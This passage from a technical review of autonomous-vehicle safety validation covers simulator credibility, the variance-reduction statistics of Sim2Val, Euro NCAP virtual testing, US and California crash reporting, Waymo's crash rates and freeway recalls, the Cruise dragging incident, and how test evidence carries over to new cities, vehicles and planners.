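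The mapping sorts most measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one family, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Safety outcomes such as collisions appeared in 34 studies, and only eight reported how often the system passed or had to disengage. A study that measures only image quality can't show whether the car would drive differently. Even the 61 studies that used more than one family may have measured images and behaviour separately without testing whether one affected the other. The mapping could not determine how many did this.

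### When accurate parts make an accurate simulation

Full track tests are expensive, so engineers often check a simulator one part at a time. They might compare its images with camera recordings and its braking with a real car's. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that even if each part matches its real counterpart, the whole system may still behave differently, because timing, correlated errors and feedback also affect the result.

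Timing can differ even when the outputs match. A company engineer quoted in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study, pointed out that a trained model may behave differently after conversion for the car's limited hardware, where delays matter more. A simulated detector can also match the real one's average miss rate without reproducing its long runs of misses. In closed-loop driving, a small difference in braking changes the next camera image, so perception may receive inputs that the component test didn't cover.

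Errors can also cancel out. For example, a simulated car might detect a pedestrian 0.3 seconds too early but brake at 5.3 m/s² when the real car manages 7 m/s². At 30 mph, the early detection shortens the stopping distance by about 4 metres and the weaker braking lengthens it by the same amount, so the simulated car stops where the real one would. At 40 mph, it stops about 2 metres beyond that point. If engineers corrected only the braking, the simulation would become less accurate at 30 mph.

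A simulated system matches the real one if each component exactly matches its real counterpart for every input it can receive while driving, including whole sequences of outputs and their timing. Comparisons in practice do not meet this standard. Reeb and colleagues' discrepancy propagation method can bound the system's failure rate even when the match is imperfect, but only if signals flow in one direction. It is not yet known how much mismatch a closed-loop test can tolerate. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose experiments that introduce discrepancies one at a time and then together, to see when their effects add up and when they cancel.

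End-to-end systems offer fewer readable signals to compare, and real and simulated images that look alike can produce different values inside a network.

### Correcting real measurements with simulated ones

An imperfect simulator can still make real measurements more precise. The method in *Sim2Val* needs n scenarios with both a real and a simulated result, and k more with only a simulated one. Let F be the real result, such as the distance to the nearest other vehicle, and G the simulated result. Engineers want to estimate the average of F over all driving of the kind these scenarios represent.

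The plain average of the n real results has variance Var(F)/n. But if those n scenarios happened to involve unusually heavy traffic, their simulated distances will also be shorter than in the k extra scenarios. Engineers can use that difference as a correction:

μ̂ = F̄ₙ − β(Ḡₙ − Ḡₖ),

where F̄ₙ and Ḡₙ are the averages over the pairs, Ḡₖ is the average over the extra simulations, and β sets the strength of the correction. If all the scenarios come from the same distribution, Ḡₙ and Ḡₖ have the same expected value. The correction is then zero on average, and μ̂ is right on average even if every simulated distance is 2 metres too long. Its variance is

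Var(μ̂) = Var(F)/n − 2β Cov(F, G)/n + β² Var(G)(1/n + 1/k).

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value,

β = [k/(n + k)] × Cov(F, G)/Var(G),

and putting this back into the formula gives

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F)/n] × [1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)],

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 can remove at most a quarter of the variance, however many simulations engineers add.

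*Sim2Val*, an NVIDIA-led paper, tested this on real drives through intersections, using 138 drives paired with simulations and 781 extra simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken about 807 drives. With this number of simulations, even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%.

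How the team made the pairs helps explain the high correlation. Each simulation replayed two seconds of a real drive and then let the software drive for eight seconds in a reconstruction of the same scene. The distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends more on how busy the intersection is than on how the car drives. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the simulator would reproduce a driving error.

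The team also tested how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, using 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. Training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command raised the correlation to about 0.6. However, the training used up 50 of the pairs, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than without simulation.

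The method improves estimates of averages but, according to its authors, may not capture safety-critical risks in the tail. Suppose F is 1 for a drive with a crash and 0 otherwise. A sample of 138 real drives will almost certainly contain no crash, so F will be zero for all of them. The estimated covariance and crash rate will then also be zero, whatever happens in the simulations.

Collecting enough real driving to observe crashes would not remove the need for a very large number of test miles. If real and simulated crashes are equally rare and the simulation reproduces half of the real ones, the correlation between them is about 0.5. Even unlimited simulation would then reduce the real driving needed to estimate a death rate only from Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to about 6.6 billion.

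### Why more simulation does not remove the error

Repeating a simulation reduces random error but does not correct errors in the simulator. If a car fails in 3% of real cut-ins but only 1% of simulated ones, 10,000 simulations will give an estimate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. A million simulations will reduce the standard error to 0.01 points, but the estimate will still be 1% instead of 3%.

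Using several simulators helps only if they have different faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) assumes that a failure in all three of its simulators is a true defect. This filters out faults peculiar to one simulator, but three simulators that all exaggerate tyre grip can produce the same wrong result. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that research has not yet shown that when simulators agree with each other, they also match physical results.

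They suggest leaving a verdict unresolved if a plausible simulator error could reverse it, and using such cases to decide which physical tests to run. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test platform based on a similar principle. The platform compares tests that mix virtual and physical elements with real runs, adds physical vehicles or equipment where credibility is low, and uses more virtual elements where it is high.

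### How assessors judge a simulator

A regulator or test organisation asks a manufacturer for evidence that its simulator is credible for a particular use, because it can't inspect every line of the simulator's code. The United Nations guidelines on the New Assessment/Test Method combine simulation with track tests and real driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios compared. A manufacturer that has checked its simulator only against driving on dry roads would need to justify using it for wet ones.

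Euro NCAP has turned the idea into a procedure. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, its 2026 programme formally accepts virtual testing of driver assistance and active safety. The virtual-testing protocol from Euro NCAP (2025) has four steps:

1. The manufacturer describes its simulation in a dossier, including the vehicle and sensor models. It also compares virtual with physical tests, using set performance measures and an ISO score for how closely the measured curves match.
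2. The manufacturer simulates the tests and predicts a colour-coded result for each cell of a grid of test conditions.
3. Euro NCAP selects cells at random. The manufacturer supplies its simulated data for them, and Euro NCAP runs the physical tests.
4. Euro NCAP validates the virtual data. In the earlier version from Euro NCAP (2024), this step applies the same score and performance measures to the selected tests.

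Choosing cells at random discourages a manufacturer from making its simulator accurate only where it expects a check. A small sample can still miss errors. If a tenth of the predictions were wrong, ten randomly chosen cells would include at least one wrong prediction only 65% of the time.

The protocol also allows idealised perception, so Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that qualifying a simulator under it doesn't show that perception is robust. For the modular model car, simulation with idealised perception reproduced none of the physical car's failures on the hard track.

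Physical tests can misrepresent reality too. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao et al., 2026) cites measurements from an outdoor rain facility that produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour when set to 10, 25 and 50. The paper distinguishes direct checks, which compare the artificial rain with natural rain, from indirect checks, which compare their effects on the system under test. An engineer who adjusts a simulator to match sensor data from the 50 mm setting, without measuring the rain, will reproduce the effects of much lighter rain.

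## What incident reports add

Incident reports describe what a system did in real traffic, so engineers do not have to show that a simulator was accurate. A report can reveal a situation that nobody thought to test, and enough reports combined with mileage give a direct estimate of the crash rate. But companies are required to report only certain events, and most reporting rules apply only after something has gone wrong.

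### What companies must report

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the federal rules for reporting crashes. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, 106 of them by May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash is any impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car need not touch anything, so a collision between two vehicles behind it can count if it braked suddenly.

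A company must report a crash within five calendar days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Reports of less serious crashes involving these systems are due by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit another vehicle or an object, or no other vehicle was involved. Makers of driver-assistance systems report only crashes that meet the first set of conditions. Notice of an alleged crash is enough to start the reporting period, and a late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day.

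The 2025 version added the $1,000 threshold and dropped an earlier one-day deadline. If another driver now bumps a stationary robotaxi and someone has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the crash may go unreported. A fall in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence of safer cars. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It declined to add near misses or fleet mileage, and described the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not designed for comparing companies.

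California adopted broader rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, and report more kinds of collision, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some of these duties take effect in stages. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

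| Event | Federal order | California |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Report within five days or by the 15th of the next month | Collision report to the DMV |
| Near miss | No report | Hard-braking data may capture some |
| Traffic violation without a crash | No report | Police notice, with a response in 72 hours |
| Safety driver takes over during a test | No report | Annual DMV report |

A traffic violation shows that the car broke a rule, whether or not anyone was in danger. A safety driver's takeover may have prevented a crash, or the driver may just have been cautious. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the latest annual figures, which cover takeovers for technical failures and for other concerns. To find out whether a takeover prevented a crash, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next, so the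 result is again subject to the simulator's errors.

Near misses are far more common than crashes and could give an earlier warning, but they are harder to define. Hard braking is easy to count, but a car that brakes hard may be responding well to someone else's mistake. A low count doesn't rule out a serious fault either, since Uber's car in Tempe delayed hard braking by a second when it should have started.

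### How reports become a crash rate

Judging a crash rate requires a count of crashes, the miles driven, and a human benchmark. Outsiders can get the count from federal data, but they usually have to get the mileage from the company. The California Assembly Transportation Committee put the count at 927 crashes in 12 months for all automated-vehicle companies. NHTSA warns on its data page that the total may include the same crash twice.

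Calculating the human benchmark takes the most work. Suppose a fleet drives 40 million miles on the surface streets of one county and is involved in 30 injury crashes, a rate of 0.75 per million miles. On the same streets, people drove 8 billion miles, and police records show 20,000 cars in injury crashes, a rate of 2.5 per million miles. The analyst counts cars rather than crashes so that each human driver in a crash adds one event to the human total, just as each robotaxi in a crash adds one to the fleet's.

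On these figures, the fleet has 70% fewer injury crashes. But drivers don't report every crash to the police, while a robotaxi company has to report even an alleged crash if it meets the reporting criteria. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes don't appear in police records. Adjusting for these missing crashes (2.5 divided by 0.68) raises the benchmark to about 3.7 per million miles and the reduction to 80%.

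The choice of roads matters just as much, because freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets. If 40% of the county's driving is on freeways, where police record 1 injury crash per million miles, the average for all roads is 1.9. Comparing the fleet with that average, without correcting for unreported crashes, would give a reduction of only 61%. The estimated reduction therefore ranges from 61% to 80% depending on the comparison used, even though the robotaxis drive the same way in each case.

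The 80% estimate is also uncertain because of chance. If crashes occur randomly, a count of 30 is consistent with an underlying average of about 20 to 43, which gives the estimate a 95% interval of 71% to 86%. That interval doesn't account for any error in the benchmark.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Its researchers described the method in an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. They counted crashes Waymo reported under the federal order, regardless of fault, and matched the human benchmark to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types. The earlier study found a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%.

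With 270 million miles, chance has little effect on the overall injury figure. If the benchmark were 3.7 injury crashes per million miles, as in the example, human drivers would have been in about 1,000 over that distance, and an 82% reduction would leave 180. The interval would then run from about 79% to 85%. Errors in the benchmark could easily shift the estimate by more than that.

Counts of serious crashes are smaller. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If human drivers would have had 60 such crashes, a 95% reduction would leave three, and the confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 85% to 99%.

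The record is still too short to show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than average. At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. They have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another vehicle. Even if these were the only two deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the national average to more than double it. Other drivers set off both crashes, but the number of deaths doesn't show whether the next fatal crash will be similar.

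Critics object to the comparison partly because Waymo does the analysis itself and supplies the mileage. Waymo can answer that the crash reports are public and that others can redo the calculation, but they still depend on the company for the mileage because NHTSA refuses to collect it. California's new mileage requirement should reduce that dependence.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent car models. The study used insurance claims instead of police reports and found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The human drivers were not necessarily sober or attentive, though, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful person in a new car.

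Robotaxis also often drive empty, with no one inside who could be injured. According to the Assembly committee, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them. The injury figure therefore probably overstates driving skill somewhat. Empty miles can't explain the whole difference, because the peer-reviewed study also found fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists.

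Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated-vehicle safety, has long argued that a good average doesn't excuse specific dangerous behaviour. A crash rate leaves out dangerous acts that don't cause a crash. The miles behind the rate also come largely from city streets, so they are weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo had its most persistent problem of 2026.

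### From one incident to a regression test

A single incident is weak evidence of how often a failure happens, but engineers can turn it into a test that every later version of the software has to pass. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over their response to police hand signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The software may have treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history when it reclassified her.

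For a case like this, the steps could be:

1. **Reconstruct the incident.** Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's logs and run the old software in it. If the old software doesn't fail, the reconstruction lacks something that mattered.
2. **Vary it.** They turn the single event into a scenario class. The officer might disappear for between half a second and ten seconds, behind a bus or a group of pedestrians, with the traffic light red or green.
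3. **Find the cause.** They give the planner the officer's true position throughout. If the car now stays stopped, the fault lies in perception or tracking. If it still moves off, the planner's own rules are to blame.
4. **Fix and retest.** They run the new software on variants that the developers did not use when designing the fix. They also include scenes in which the officer waves the car on, because a car that never moved again would pass every test of staying stopped.
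5. **Keep the test.** The scenario class joins the regression set, the collection of tests that engineers repeat for each new version.
6. **Watch for recurrence.** The company searches its fleet's recordings for similar events.

Steps 1 and 4 need repeated runs if the outcome varies. Suppose the old software fails in 40% of runs. A useless fix would still pass two runs in a row 36% of the time, but ten in a row only 0.6% of the time.

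Step 6 requires a record of the times when nothing went wrong. If the old software failed at one in 10,000 junctions where an officer was directing traffic, the fleet would have to pass about 30,000 such junctions without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software's failure rate is lower. Waymo finished installing its hand-signal update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. A robotaxi "recall" is often a software update to cars that the company owns, and the public may hear about the fault only after it has been fixed.

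### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo went through much of this sequence in 2026, and the problem came back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted and later amended, covers the first two recorded episodes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the autumn events from the second recall filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
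| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving after a software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in which cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
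| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. In the original filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and extra operational protocols. In the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo explained that the new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, slowed the car when it might be inside one, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo changed how it identified planned roadworks and allowed its remote staff to help more if a car drove into one. Every car capable of driverless operation had the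 software by 29 June.

According to the June filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. If a car doesn't recognise the zone, the fault is in perception or the map, but if it recognises the zone and drives in to avoid something else, the fault is in the planner. Because of the "and/or", an outside reader can't tell how many of the 13 events had each cause or which module needed the larger correction.

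Waymo's second filing, as Wilkins quotes it, again involves cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The June remedy targeted both weaknesses, so it evidently didn't cover every way road crews close a lane. Each correction also seems to have addressed only part of the hazard. Waymo improved its awareness of freeway closures after Phoenix, but a month later seven cars drove between cones. Three more did so in the days after the 6 November update.

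Other explanations are possible. A later release could have weakened the June fix. The November recall covers 4,488 cars and includes the sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not, so some of the later events may have involved cars with different sensors and software. The fleet had also grown. If the June update removed 90% of the failures but the cars met ten times as many closures in the autumn, the number of events would stay the same. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the software version in each event and the number of closures the fleet handled correctly.

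The events were not independent either. All 13 in the June filing happened on three dates. Cars that share software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so one misread set of cones can affect every car that arrives that night. The usual formulas for a failure rate assume independent events, so they would make an estimate based on these 13 look more precise than it is.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall. The federal crash order therefore didn't require a report on any of them, and they had no effect on Waymo's injury rate. NHTSA learned of the defect through recall law, which requires manufacturers to report a safety defect even if nobody has crashed.

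California responded to this pattern by banning Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and an incident on Highway 280 in which a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV's spokesperson dates an incursion by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, while the recall filing gives 9 November for an incursion by three cars. These could be two events or one event with a wrong date, so even counting incidents requires carefully matching records.

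The California freeway ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways elsewhere; *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that it had used them in five of its operating areas. Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the risk in the meantime, but it prevents the company from gathering evidence that a new fix works there.

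A similar sequence may have occurred with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had received new software by the time Waymo filed the report. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy had failed, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to Claims Journal.

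Some filings narrow down the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded lanes on faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting water that it might be unable to cross. Perception had detected a possible hazard, so the more obvious weakness was in the response. Crash reports usually give outsiders less information. Under the federal order, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and parts of the written account. Outside researchers need these items to connect a crash with a particular module or software release.

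### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

In its recall filing, Cruise explained that the software had classified the impact as a side collision. After some collisions the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane, which is reasonable if another vehicle has scraped its door. Here the rule was dangerous because the woman was under the car. Engineers Cruise later hired found that her legs were visible to a side camera, but the software did not track her as a person.

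Developers could have tested pedestrian detection, collision detection and pulling over separately without finding this fault. Many simulated tests would have missed it too, because they end when the car hits something and so don't cover what it does in the next ten seconds. Adaptive stress testing, for instance, ends a run when it reaches a failure.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one collision per 10 million miles, a fleet that drove five million miles would have had a 61% chance of not having one. The crash revealed a problem that planned tests and moderate mileage would probably have missed, but engineers learned of it only after someone was hurt.

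The value of that lesson depended on Cruise telling regulators what had happened. Its staff met officials the next day and played a video, but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV said it had seen the recording only up to the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. Without the dragging, the incident looked like a crash that a human driver had caused and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. But the dragging involved the fault that could recur in the rest of the fleet, and Cruise's cars stayed in driverless service in San Francisco for another three weeks.

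The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and it admitted in a separate criminal case to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The federal system still relies mainly on companies to describe their own crashes. In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification. The agency declined, saying that verification would delay important information and that it also checks police reports, news coverage and complaints. Those sources can reveal that a crash took place, but investigators usually need the car's own logs, which the company holds, to learn what the software detected and decided in the seconds around it.

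## Carrying evidence over to new places and new software

A company that has tests, simulations and incident reports for one city usually wants to drive in another or has already changed the software. Repeating every test would be slow and expensive, so engineers need to work out which old results still apply.

### Reweighting old results

The failure rate in a place is a sum over scenario classes:

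failure rate = Σ pᵢqᵢ,

where pᵢ is the exposure to class i, as a share of all the scenarios the car meets there, and qᵢ is the probability that the system fails in a scenario of that class. In the table below, engineers have measured the failure probabilities in city A and want to know the rate in city B.

| Scenario class | Failure probability | Exposure in A | Exposure in B | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
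|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along a lane | 10⁻⁷ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Crossing a junction | 10⁻⁶ | 0.099 | 0.19 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The same system fails more than four times as often in B. Nearly four fifths of its failures there come from a class that makes up 1% of the scenarios, so that class's frequency is the figure engineers most need to measure accurately. They can measure it with human drivers before the system drives in B.

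*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this kind of reweighting for test sets that don't match the expected driving. The alternative is to draw a new random sample. By the paper's formula, engineers who expect a failure rate of about p₀/2 need roughly 7.7/p₀ random tests to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p₀. If p₀ is one in a million, they need about 7.7 million tests for every new city.

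Reweighting gives the right answer for B only if the classes are the same in both cities, the failure probability within each class is unchanged, and the tests in A covered every class that occurs in B. The failure probability within a class can change if, for example, pedestrians step out from behind low cars in A but from behind tall vans in B. The car then detects them later in B and fails more often. Engineers can split the class by the height of the parked vehicle, so that the difference between the cities becomes a difference in how often each class occurs. But finer classes leave fewer tests in each and make it more likely that B contains a class nobody tested in A.

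A scenario class that was never tested can add more to the failure rate than all the tested classes combined. Suppose B has trams, A has none, and one in 10,000 scenarios in B involves a tram. The tests in A provide no evidence about the failure probability in those scenarios, which could in principle be as high as 1. Trams could therefore add up to 10⁻⁴ to B's failure rate, about 80 times the total for B in the table. The true figure is probably far lower, but showing that requires tests with trams.

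### A bound when tests and traffic differ

The example treats the failure probabilities as known. For rare failures, engineers often know only how many tests the system has passed. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate the highest failure probability compatible with such a record.

Let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i, all without a failure. The chance of so clean a record is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ, which is at most exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). For 95% confidence, the method discards every combination of failure probabilities that gives the record less than a 5% chance. Any combination that remains satisfies

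Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.

The bound is the largest value of Σ pᵢqᵢ within this limit. Raising qᵢ uses up the allowance of 3 at a rate of nᵢ and increases the failure rate at a rate of pᵢ. The worst case therefore spends the whole allowance on the class with the largest ratio of pᵢ to nᵢ:

failure rate ≤ 3 × max(pᵢ/nᵢ).

If the N tests have the same mix of classes as the traffic, every ratio equals 1/N and the bound is 3/N, as in the rule for event-free miles. If the mix differs, 3/N is multiplied by the largest factor by which any class is more common in traffic than in the tests.

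Suppose a system has passed 10 million tests drawn in the proportions of city A's traffic, so its bound there is 3 × 10⁻⁷. In city B, the pedestrian class is ten times as common, so the bound is ten times as high. The developer can bring it back down to 3 × 10⁻⁷ by passing another 90,000 pedestrian tests and 910,000 junction tests, without repeating all 10 million. This is enough because every class then has at least as many tests as it would in 10 million drawn from B's own traffic.

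Bishop and Povyakalo also show how to prepare for an unpredictable change. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them in the rarest of five classes, and the bound is 0.1%. If that class becomes 10 percentage points more common, the simple formula gives a bound of 5.1%, which is somewhat pessimistic because an exact calculation gives 4.0%. With 300 extra tests of the rarest class, a 10-point rise in any class raises the bound to at most about 0.23%. With 300 extra tests of all five classes, the bound stays at 0.1%.

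The method comes from nuclear safety, where a protection system has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. It assumes that the tests are independent, that the tester notices every failure, and that no failures occur. A protection system fits these assumptions fairly well, because it restarts from the same state after each shutdown and the correct response is easy to define. A car, however, carries its position, speed and tracking history from one scenario into the next, and people can disagree about whether it braked too late. A learned planner also rarely passes millions of varied tests without a failure, and after each failure the developer has to correct the software and start counting again. The bound is therefore most useful for narrow and severe failures, such as hitting a pedestrian the car could have avoided.

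*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) relaxes the assumption that tests are independent. Its model has a second parameter, the probability that one failure follows another. If that probability is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so for the same overall failure rate, runs begin about a tenth as often as isolated failures would. The software is then much more likely to pass every test by luck, and N passes give an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 30/N instead of 3/N.

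The bound allows for a new mix of situations, but it doesn't help if the system is more likely to fail within the same class of situation in the new place. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Moving a driving model to another vehicle

A new vehicle can change the failure probability in every class at once, since its cameras sit at different heights and its software runs at a different rate. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues at Toyota's North American research division and the University of North Texas tested publicly released driving models on data from their own vehicles.

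Perception failed first. A detector trained on nuScenes images scored 0.041 for vehicles on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the team had given it the correct positions of the five new cameras. The network still depended on the old cameras' field of view, their height above the road and the half-second between their images. The new cameras recorded ten images a second, and at that rate another detector gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 m/s. Correcting for these three differences without retraining raised the first detector's score to 0.420.

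Better detection usually improved driving, but by much less than it raised detection scores. In simulated 16-second drives, the corrections raised the success rate of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner using that detector's output, from 71.4% to 79.9%. Given the true positions of all objects in view, the planner succeeded in 89.7% of drives. Corrections to a third detector nearly doubled its detection score, but the success rate of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, slipped from 59.4% to 58.9%.

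The team also adapted a released camera-based planner to its new surroundings, using a 13.2 km human drive through a city centre. They tested each version in 90 four-second simulated events.

| Version of the planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Trained on the local human driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then trained to raise its open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
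| Or then trained on the results of following its own plans | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version of the adaptation with the highest open-loop score had the most collisions. Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of each plan. The car follows a plan for only about half a second before it makes a new one. In that version, the first part of the plan was on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed, so the car sped up a little at every replanning. Such an error barely affects the open-loop score. Making the first part of a human drive 1 m/s faster changed the score by less than 0.001. The best version learned from drives in which each plan started from the speed and position that the previous plan had produced, and its error was only −0.07 m/s.

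The closed-loop results come from a generative world model, so Zhu and colleagues checked whether the simulation itself caused failures. A car that followed the recorded human path completed all 90 events. They also ran real images through the simulator and compared the plans made from the output with those made from the original images. The plans' end points differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

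These are useful checks against false alarms near the human path. They are much weaker evidence about the images the planner receives after leaving that path, where no real images exist for comparison. The other road users also repeated their recorded movements. The released planner had failed an open-loop test in half the events, so 95.2% does not estimate its success rate in ordinary traffic. A drive on the real street would be the obvious next test.

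Small model cars make physical tests cheaper, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a test with real sensors and motors at reduced scale does not by itself show that a full-size car would behave the same way.

### Moving a planner to another city

A good published benchmark score often doesn't show that a planner would cope with a city it has never seen. *CityGen* (2026) notes, for example, that the usual procedure for nuScenes trains and tests models on scenes from both Boston and Singapore.

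*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner called SparseDrive only on Boston. Its plans led to a collision in 0.01% of open-loop tests there, and in 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% of tests in three Singapore districts. The highest Singapore rate is about five times the lowest, so a single figure for the city would hide large differences between districts. A method that adjusts the planner while it drives reduced the three rates to 0.06%, 0.25% and 0.47%, still well above Boston's. An earlier paper, *RoCA* (2025), reports a rate of 0.114% for the same planner and the same move from Boston to Singapore, which its own method reduced to 0.096%, so the rate evidently depends on the test procedure as well as the city.

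The largest closed-loop comparison is *Shift & Drift*, by Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026). They tested planners developed on nuPlan, a collection of driving data from US cities and Singapore, in 1,182 scenarios that drones had recorded in four German cities and San Francisco. In the version of the test reported below, other road users repeat their recorded movements, and scores run from 0 to 100.

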